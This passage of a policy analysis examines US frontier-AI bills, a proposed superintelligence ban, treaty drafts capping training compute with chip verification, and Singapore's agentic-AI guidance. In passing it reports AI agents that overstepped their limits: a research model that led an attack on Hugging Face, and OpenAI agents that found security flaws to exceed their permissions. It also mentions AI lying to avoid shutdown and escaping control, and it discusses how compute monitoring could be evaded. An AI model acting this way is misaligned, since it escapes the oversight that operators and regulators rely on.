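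The thresholds are another problem. The Under Secretary could raise the figures for compute, revenue and spending but never lower them, so a developer that matched today's best models with less than 10^26 operations would escape every tier. King, who supports the bill, concedes this and would let the compute figure move both ways and add benchmark scores as a second trigger. He also notes that a company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue and so avoid an IVO. He would therefore make either high revenue or high spending enough for the top tier. It would be simpler to drop the revenue test, because an either-or rule might also catch a big retailer that had merely fine-tuned someone else's frontier model.

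State preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law, has drawn the most opposition. The introduced bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. King reads this as a limit on new state rules, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. If the summary is right, there could be a gap, because the override has no delayed start while developers would get a year to publish their federal frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology saw much the same danger in OpenAI's plan. Adding a sentence to the bill that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties begin would close the gap.

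Supporters say one national rule would spare companies duplicate reports and contradictory requirements. The bill's override of state law is also much narrower than the one in the June draft, and leaves states free to protect children and regulate how people use AI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the June draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him describing the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

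Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would let members of the public, including employees, report safety incidents in confidence, but it would not protect an employee who was then fired. The June draft did include whistleblower protections.

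### Prospects after the November elections

In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. But Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement.

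The biggest change is that state laws "more protective" than the federal one would remain in force. Trahan published a summary on November 19 but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It may be hard to tell which laws qualify, since a state might cover more companies than the federal law but give them longer to report an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide.

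The change also gives many companies less reason to support the bill. They want a federal law mainly because it would replace the state ones, so they have less to gain if stricter state laws survive.

Any bill that has not passed by early January will have to start again in the new Congress. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has been handling the bill (Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto. President Trump's position is hard to predict. In February his staff called a Utah bill with similar duties "unfixable", but in September he and AI companies signed an accord accepting that its steps might later become law.

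None of the three speakers on the December 1 panel expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. That seems right, given the Senate numbers and the split between the sponsors. A narrower law on incident reports or emergency powers has a better chance. Until Congress passes a law, the state laws will remain the main binding rules for frontier developers in the US. Illinois's law takes effect on January 1.

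## A US bill to ban superintelligence and require approval for advanced AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make building superintelligence a crime, temporarily halt work on the most advanced models, and then require federal approval for them. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would go much further than the FRONTIER Act, under which companies could still train and release models without permission.

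### A ban, a pause and a licence

The bill would permanently ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A second prohibition covers systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to speed up AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. The bill would therefore cover unreleased research models, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

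The bill would pause development of advanced systems, reportedly those trained with more than 10^25 operations, until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. The EU uses the same threshold for its stricter duties but lets development continue.

The sponsors' summaries give no end date for the pause, so its length would depend heavily on the president's view of AI. A president could prolong the pause by leaving the rules unwritten or end it quickly with weak rules. The day before the bill was introduced, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

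According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), once the rules were in place, developers would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public release. Tom's Guide adds that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models. This licensing system would start much earlier than China's filing requirement. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

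Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide reports that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

### How the definition changed

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary of their bill, defined superintelligence partly as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". AGI matches human ability by definition, so that wording would have banned it permanently. Axios points out that on the same day, OpenAI's president suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be AGI, which would have been close to admitting a crime if the bill had been law.

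The definition had narrowed by the time the sponsors introduced the bill. In their release that day, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Roll Call and the Associated Press also describe the bill as covering systems that exceed human ability. A system that only equals people would no longer count as superintelligent. "Most domains" is also stricter than "a broad range", which a model might meet by doing a few dozen kinds of office work well.

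The newer wording is still ambiguous. "Human" performance could mean that of a typical adult or of the best specialist in each field, and a model could easily outperform the first but not the second. "Most domains" requires a list of domains, and the result could depend on whether the list counts mathematics as one domain or ten. The word "cognitive" is clearer, because it means that a system would not be exempt from the ban just because it could not walk or use its hands.

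The September 3 summary also covered AI that "can easily be modified" to reach human level, a phrase the later release omits. This clause would stop a company from building a superintelligence and switching off a few abilities to keep it legal. But a modification that is easy for a company with ten thousand chips may be impossible for a hobbyist. It is also unclear whether connecting copies of a model would count as modifying it. OpenAI's agents achieved more through their message board than one agent probably could have, so a model that is legal on its own might become illegal when used in a group.

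The second part of the definition covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government". It does not require general ability, so a specialised system that could design and spread a deadly enough pathogen might qualify. The September 3 version mentioned "undermining" the US government, which an effective propaganda bot could arguably do. The later release sensibly drops the word. The remaining difficulty is that an AI's power to overthrow a government depends partly on what it can access. The same model could be far more dangerous managing military communications than confined to an isolated server.

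### The precursor traits

The narrower definition matters less than it seems, because the bill also makes a system illegal if it has even one precursor trait. According to Reason, the bill lists six of these traits, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

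An AGI could do the work of a competent AI researcher, so it would almost certainly have the first trait. The bill would still ban AGI in practice, even though AGI no longer fits its definition of superintelligence.

The bill might also ban some current models. Reason notes that the sponsors' press release says AI models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". A court could read the bill more narrowly and decide that "automate" means automating the whole research process. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is harder to read narrowly. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

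Deception, as Roll Call describes it, is an even broader trait. Almost any chatbot can bluff in a card game if a user asks it to, so it has the capacity to deceive humans. Lawmakers have good reason to worry about a system that lies to its operators to avoid being shut down. To single out such systems, the rule would have to depend on how a system tends to behave as well as what it can do.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide says it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is probably right for small models but much less certain for the leading ones. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the prohibited capability. This could work for biological weapons, where developers can filter the training data. It would hardly work for AI research, which consists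 largely of writing code and running experiments. Removing those skills would also drive away many of the model's customers.

### Who would decide?

A developer would have to make the first judgement before training, when it could only predict the new model's abilities from those of smaller or older models. The requirement to submit a plan would at least let the department question that prediction. Once the model existed, the department could inspect it, with advice from a board of AI experts.

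To send someone to prison, prosecutors would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the system exceeded human performance in most domains or could have disempowered humanity. Nobody can safely test the second claim directly, so the evidence would be tests of separate skills, such as hacking and persuasion. Experts would argue about whether those skills together posed a threat to humanity.

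A better design would have the department publish its domains and tests, and make a formal finding about a named model. Criminal penalties would then apply to people who ignored the finding. The FRONTIER Act works roughly like this, since its prison sentences are for wilful violations of an order. But a finding could come too late if a system escaped control quickly, so there is good reason to keep some form of approval before training.

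### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would have the U.S. Energy Department gather evidence before Congress decided what to prohibit. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who refused, or released a model without complying, would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

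A developer would have to take part in the tests and would get a report on the risks, but could then release the model however bad the results were. The tests would include attempts by skilled attackers to get around a model's safeguards, and some of the tests would be classified.

Some of the bill's definitions are very loose. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "operates beyond the scope intended", so an airline's chatbot that gave out recipes would technically qualify. This does little harm because the term is used mainly to define what testers should study, but similarly loose definitions in the Sanders bill could lead to someone being imprisoned.

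Its definition of superintelligence uses much of the same wording as the Sanders bill's September 3 summary, including "match or exceed" and "can easily be modified". But it requires three characteristics together. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. The definitions would sort some hypothetical systems quite differently:

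| System | Sanders bill, September 3 summary | Sanders bill, September 23 release | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions as well as people in most fields, but cannot act alone | Superintelligent | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent |
| Answers questions better than people in most fields, but cannot act alone | Superintelligent | Superintelligent | Not superintelligent |
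| Works alone for months, matches people in most fields and can retrain itself to evade control | Superintelligent | Not superintelligent, but banned for its precursor traits | Superintelligent |
| Can design and spread a pathogen that would wipe out humanity, but has no other skills | Probably superintelligent | Probably superintelligent | Not superintelligent |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not make any of these systems illegal. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent framework with licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary could propose a replacement for the 10^26 threshold, but only Congress could approve it.

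The bill's text is ambiguous about whether it can be enforced against a system that stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper concluded that it cannot, and the ban on deployment covers only outside access. But the daily fine also applies to a developer that refuses to take part in testing, and a company can become a covered developer just by preparing to train a model for commercial use. A model that the company never intended to use commercially could still escape enforcement.

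### The case for a ban

Most laws can punish people after they cause harm, but this may not work for a system that nobody can control. There might be no way to switch it off and, in the worst case, nobody left to prosecute its makers. A ban therefore has to apply before the system exists. If AI is speeding up AI research, as METR's estimate suggests, there may be little time between the first clear warning and a system too powerful to stop. This is the best argument for banning precursor traits, but it does not justify defining them so broadly.

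Some of the people building these systems agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed the bill in a statement shared with the Associated Press. He thinks that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Sanders also cites a July statement in which more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI would develop too fast for people to understand or control, as reported in NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026).

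These statements deserve weight because AI companies' staff know the technology well and may lose money if the government stops it. But the passage Sanders quotes from the July warning describes a risk and does not call for a ban. Scholz supports a ban "for the foreseeable future", which may be shorter than the permanent one in the bill. If researchers learned how to control a superintelligence, building one would remain illegal until Congress changed the law. A ban that Congress had to renew every few years would fit Scholz's argument better.

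The sponsors also point to the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying last year that they would halt development if they could not make their systems safe. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. A company that pauses alone lets its competitors get ahead, so it has a strong reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough. A legal pause would remove much of that pressure by stopping its US rivals too.

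### Objections at home

The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Reason treats this as a separate problem from the unclear definitions, but each makes the other worse. Recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so a researcher whose model developed a surprising ability should be safe from prosecution. Leading developers, however, already know that their models help with AI research, so they could risk prosecution without knowing how much help is too much. US courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what is illegal, and the precursor rule would invite such a challenge.

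The bill could also delay useful technology. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs too. A specialised drug-discovery model might well stay below the compute threshold and have none of the traits, but a general model that could plan and run a whole medical research project is less likely to be legal, since many of the same skills are useful in AI research.

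Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how long the pause lasts. A year's delay would be a small loss if it avoided even a modest chance of human extinction. An indefinite delay is harder to defend, especially if the department never finished its rules.

The bill is still in committee and will expire when the current Congress ends in January. Casar now favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. Asked on the podcast *Machine Gods* how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

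Recursive self-improvement would be hard to define in law. Common Dreams describes it as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input", but a company could get around that definition by having an employee occasionally click "approve". A ban on all AI help with AI research would cover ordinary coding assistants. A more sensible ban would target systems that choose experiments, run them and train their successors without serious human review. The disclosures and audits in Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would help lawmakers find out how close companies are to building such systems.

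### Would development move abroad?

A US ban would not stop a Chinese company from building superintelligence. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would make it US policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but the domestic pause would not depend on either.

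Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control, and says Ronald Reagan was smart enough to negotiate a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports talking to China more than it supports pausing first, because Reagan's treaty required both countries to give up missiles. If CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap with DeepSeek is right, a US pause much longer than that could end American companies' lead. Export controls on chips might give the US more time.

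The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Congress could add these ideas to the bill by limiting the first pause to six months and extending it only if China accepted similar limits and inspections.

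## Treaty proposals: a limit on training compute, or an international agency

A US ban on superintelligence would bind only the companies that US law can reach, so some researchers have drafted global rules. One approach is a treaty that would cap training compute worldwide, with the US and China as its main enforcers. The other is an agency under the United Nations that would set conditions for developing AGI.

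The most detailed treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think superintelligence could well cause human extinction if companies build it before anyone knows how to control it. Their draft would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

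### A ceiling on training

The draft regulates training runs by how much compute they use. Developers need no permission for runs below 10^22 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and inspectors can watch them. The draft bans runs above 10^24, and it also bans using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model.

The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold for stricter duties and a hundredth of California's. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one above the ceiling.

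Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do but, like lawmakers, they limit training compute instead. They set the limit low to allow for error and for better algorithms, which get more capability from the same compute. They note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, so navies had to scrap ships.

Before a training run between the two thresholds, the developer would report its code, its data and the compute it expected to use. Inspectors from both the US and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities. That body could also make exceptions, even above the ceiling, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

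The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors need to measure only compute. This avoids a problem with the Sanders bill, under which prosecutors would have to prove that a system was superintelligent.

### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training compute unless they know where the chips are, so countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

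The number 16 comes from simple arithmetic. Running fairly efficiently, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore do some training that needs approval, but could hardly reach the ceiling.

Owners would keep their chips. Inspectors could visit large data centres where they are, but a small firm might have to move its chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

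The treaty's technical body would coordinate tracking new chips from the factory onwards. This looks feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. Members could not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join.

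Companies could keep running existing models as long as inspectors could tell that they were not training new ones. Otherwise they would have to switch the chips off.

Scher and colleagues' plan puts few restrictions on existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to do much to advance AI research. METR's November 2026 findings on Anthropic's models suggest that this is no longer true. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict how people use some existing models, which is much more intrusive than stopping new training.

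### Limits on research

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would gradually make a fixed compute limit ineffective. It uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10^22 operations to do what takes 10^24 today, without needing permission.

The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, and auditors would work on site at some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They would consider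 paying people as well as punishing them, and cite a centre set up in 1994 that kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

Restricting research is probably the hardest part of the treaty to defend, and the authors say they are not excited about it. Members would have to ban publishing or even teaching the prohibited work, and US courts might well treat that as an unconstitutional limit on speech. The closest US precedent is a 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

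### Inspections and responses to violations

A member that suspected another of cheating could request a "challenge inspection". The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other monitoring.

A serious flaw in the draft treaty is that the US and China could each veto a challenge inspection of their own territory. They would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which must approve each of these inspections by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models the inspections, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. On a council of two, both members would have to object to block an inspection.

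The response to a violation would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member would not need a vote first, though the council would review the action. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

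Scher and colleagues state this explicitly because they think the treaty depends on deterrence. The threat is credible against a small country but much less so against China or the US, because a nuclear power that had promised not to retaliate might do so anyway if its own territory were attacked. The main deterrent between those two would be that cheating restarts the race.

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries could still use force if it then tried to build superintelligence.

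### What inspectors could verify today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling chips on a scale from ready to use to speculative. The ones a treaty most needs are generally the least ready.

| What inspectors need to know | What they can do now | What they cannot yet do |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Find large data centres from trade data, power use and site visits | Reliably find smuggled chips and small clusters |
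| Whether chips are training a model | Identify AI training with 95% accuracy when the cloud company cooperates | Rely on that accuracy when an operator disguises the work |
| How much compute a run used | Check the operator's records and the chips' own counters | Trust those counters if the operator is dishonest |
| How a developer trained a model | Inspect code and data on site | Prove that the declared training is what took place, without seeing company secrets |

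The chips' counters already record operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. A tamper-resistant meter would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. If work started today, the meters would become common sometime between about 2032 and 2034.

Methods for proving how a developer trained a model are also some way from being ready. Under the proposed approach, the developer would save the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at regular intervals. An inspector would then repeat part of the training to check whether it leads from one saved version to the next. Researchers have not yet shown that this is secure and efficient enough for large models.

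Verifying a chip's location is closer to being practical. A chip can answer coded messages from several dozen servers around the world, and the delays show roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Setting up this system and running it for several years might cost under $1 million.

Ansari argues that chips do not have to be tamper-proof. A government laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but not thousands, so it may be enough if tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals and cameras at nuclear sites in a similar way.

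Until better hardware exists, a treaty would have to rely on cruder methods. Inspectors could live at the large data centres or confirm that the chips had no power. Cutting the power is hard to cheat on, but it would also shut down useful AI services. As a compromise, the treaty could require slow connections between chips, since running a model needs much less communication than training one. But companies have already trained models with 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, so this may not work for long.

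### Is it getting too late?

Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments are losing the ability to enforce such a regime. He lists 15 developments that would make enforcement harder, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. Three of the four reversible ones are political, such as a government refusing to admit inspectors.

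The release of a dangerous model, one of the five events that are almost impossible to reverse, would do the most damage. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so inspectors would have to start watching very small clusters. A country also has no known way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of the model. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

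Algorithms may also be improving faster than the draft assumed. Barnett cites estimates of threefold to sixtyfold improvement a year. At the sixtyfold rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 a little over a year from now. Limits on human researchers would slow this progress less once AI systems did most of the research.

He recommends some fairly cheap steps that would keep the option of a halt open. Governments would find out where chips are, require location tracking in new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They would also fund monitoring technology, make developers report new abilities, and keep chip manufacturing limited to a few countries.

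The last step could backfire. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can speed up the growth of a rival's chip industry. If China built its own full supply chain, its chips would be much harder for outsiders to count.

The case for acting early is still good, because several of the losses are permanent and most of the steps would be useful even if no government ever wanted a halt. But Barnett accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which means it may already have passed.

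### A UN agency that certifies national licences

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) would leave licensing to national governments. A UN AGI agency would certify that each country's licensing procedure met common standards. One participant compared this to aviation, where countries test their own pilots and the UN coordinates the rules.

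Before getting a licence, a developer would have to prove that its system was safe and aligned with recognised values. Authorised outsiders could then inspect the system without warning. The UN agency would watch for signs of superintelligence and write protocols for how AGIs from different countries interact. Together with governments, it could intercept chip deliveries to serious repeat offenders and cut off their electricity. But the licences would cover only non-military AGI, and rival countries would fear military projects most.

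The proposals come with a survey that ran from November 15 to December 31, 2023. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. They rated how effective five models of global governance would be:

| Model | Rated high or very high | Number rating it |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and NGOs, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% | 179 |
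| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with other international bodies | 47% | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 187 |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% | 180 |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 190 |

The ratings span only ten points, so no model was a clear favorite. The 45% rating for AGI that nobody owns is also hard to reconcile with licensing, since there would be no obvious company to license. The Millennium Project recruited participants largely through its own network, so the figures do not represent the views of AI experts in general.

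When people scored possible features of the system out of ten, 70% gave a nine or ten to the ability to switch off an AGI that broke the rules, but only 38% scored the power to intercept chips and electricity that highly. Many seem to have wanted strong controls on AGI but were less keen on giving a UN body strong powers over countries and companies.

### An agency with powers of its own

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024), a report for the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much more powerful agency. IAIGO would enforce a moratorium on unauthorised AGI development, approve research projects, coordinate an international research programme and certify each AGI before deployment. Large computing facilities would need licences. Member states would mainly enforce IAIGO's decisions at home, so national licensing would matter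 much less than in the Millennium Project's plan.

IAIGO could cut off a violator's computing power, fine it and restrict its trade in AI hardware. In an emergency, the chair of its council and two deputies could order a dangerous system shut down, and the full council would review the order within 48 hours.

To get a certificate, a system would have to obey its ethical limits in more than 99.99% of 10,000 test scenarios, which means all of them. It would also have to obey every test command to shut down and complete at least three months of observation. These numbers mean little until someone decides what the scenarios are.

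The compute figures also need revision. One of IAIGO's thresholds for AGI development is a training run of 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10^22 operations. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 that was far from AGI, used almost seven times as much.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes a plan between the treaty and the UN plans. The countries that make advanced chips would set up an agency like the IAEA and agree on compute limits with it, and those limits would become law in every member country. Chips would report their use directly to the agency. The division of labour is clear, but the plan depends on secure metering that is still years away.

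### Where governments stand

Governments have agreed to much less than these drafts propose. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments discuss policy, but neither can inspect a data centre or refuse a licence.

The US and China agreed in 2024 to limit AI's control over nuclear weapons. They now have a dialogue on AI and held further talks in November 2026, but neither has accepted a limit on training compute or foreign inspectors in its data centres. President Trump promised the UN in September to "only encourage superintelligence", which suggests the US is unlikely to accept such restrictions.

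Scher and colleagues sketch six stages for reaching and using their treaty. The first includes a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. The second adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on a ceiling start only in the third. The two countries have done parts of the first two stages at most.

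Some of the pressure for further international governance comes from inside the AI companies. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI that automates its own development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

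Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The companies want the option of pausing later, with a third party to support it. The statement therefore supports Barnett's preparatory steps but not a ban on training above 10^24 operations, which would stop the signatories' own work.

### Cheating, concentrated power and refusal

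The draft's figures show how a country might cheat. If 16 H100s take two years to reach the ceiling, 400 would take about a month, and those 400 chips would have cost roughly $12.5 million in 2025. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to find data centres with 10,000 chips, but are unsure whether they could find those with 1,000.

However, a run just above the ceiling would only match models that already exist. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, a secret project would need about 3,200 H100s for a year. It would also need skilled staff, any of whom might accept another country's offer of asylum. So cheating on a useful scale would be risky today, but it would get easier every year if the limits on research failed.

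Concentration of power is a harder problem. The US and China could amend the treaty without any other member's consent. Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a reasonable answer to an American worried about government overreach, but it will not satisfy Brazil or India, which would have to let two foreign powers decide how they could use their own chips.

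IAIGO would share power more widely, since no country would have a veto and no bloc could cast more than 40% of the assembly's votes. But the US and China would have less reason to join an organisation that could outvote them, and a treaty without them would not stop most leading developers. A compromise would let the two countries keep their vetoes over the ceiling and give other members a vote on exceptions and amendments.

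Finally, the great powers may refuse. Barnett points out that the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mistrust. But missiles are much easier to count than copies of a model, and the US would be giving up a technological lead. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders would agree to a halt if they understood the danger. But leaders might understand the argument and still think that the risk was small, or that their own side could manage it.

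A small trial would reveal more about what the American and Chinese governments would accept than further argument would. Christoph suggests testing compute monitoring at three data centres before extending it worldwide. Even one site in each country would show whether the two could tolerate each other's inspectors, and neither would have to agree to a limit on training compute first.

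## Guidance for organisations that deploy agents: Singapore and Australia

Most AI laws and treaty drafts concern the companies that build powerful models. But a retailer or bank that deploys an agent also makes choices that affect safety, such as whether the agent can spend money without approval. Singapore's government has published advice on these choices, and Australia's has funded a study of what changes when agents from different organisations interact. Neither document is binding.

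### Singapore's framework

Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on January 22, 2026 and version 1.5 on May 20. The framework is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build the agents themselves or buy them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

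The May version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Its main additions are:

- the risks of systems with several agents;
- two new factors in risk assessment, which are the complexity of the system and the use of other companies' agents;
- ways to check that human reviewers are still paying attention;
- a review process for changes, because a small change to one agent can affect others;
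- more case studies, including one on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

IMDA distinguishes between what an agent can do and how much it decides for itself. For example, an agent that can read every file but change none has limited powers, even if it plans its own work. IMDA advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, make it follow a set procedure where one exists, and have a way to take it offline. It also says an agent should never have more authority than the person it acts for.

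The most useful advice is to enforce these limits in software rather than in instructions. An agent told not to delete records might still delete them, but an agent whose account lacks permission to do so would first have to find a security flaw. OpenAI's agents found such flaws in July, so software limits still need monitoring.

For example, the automation company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

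### When a person should approve

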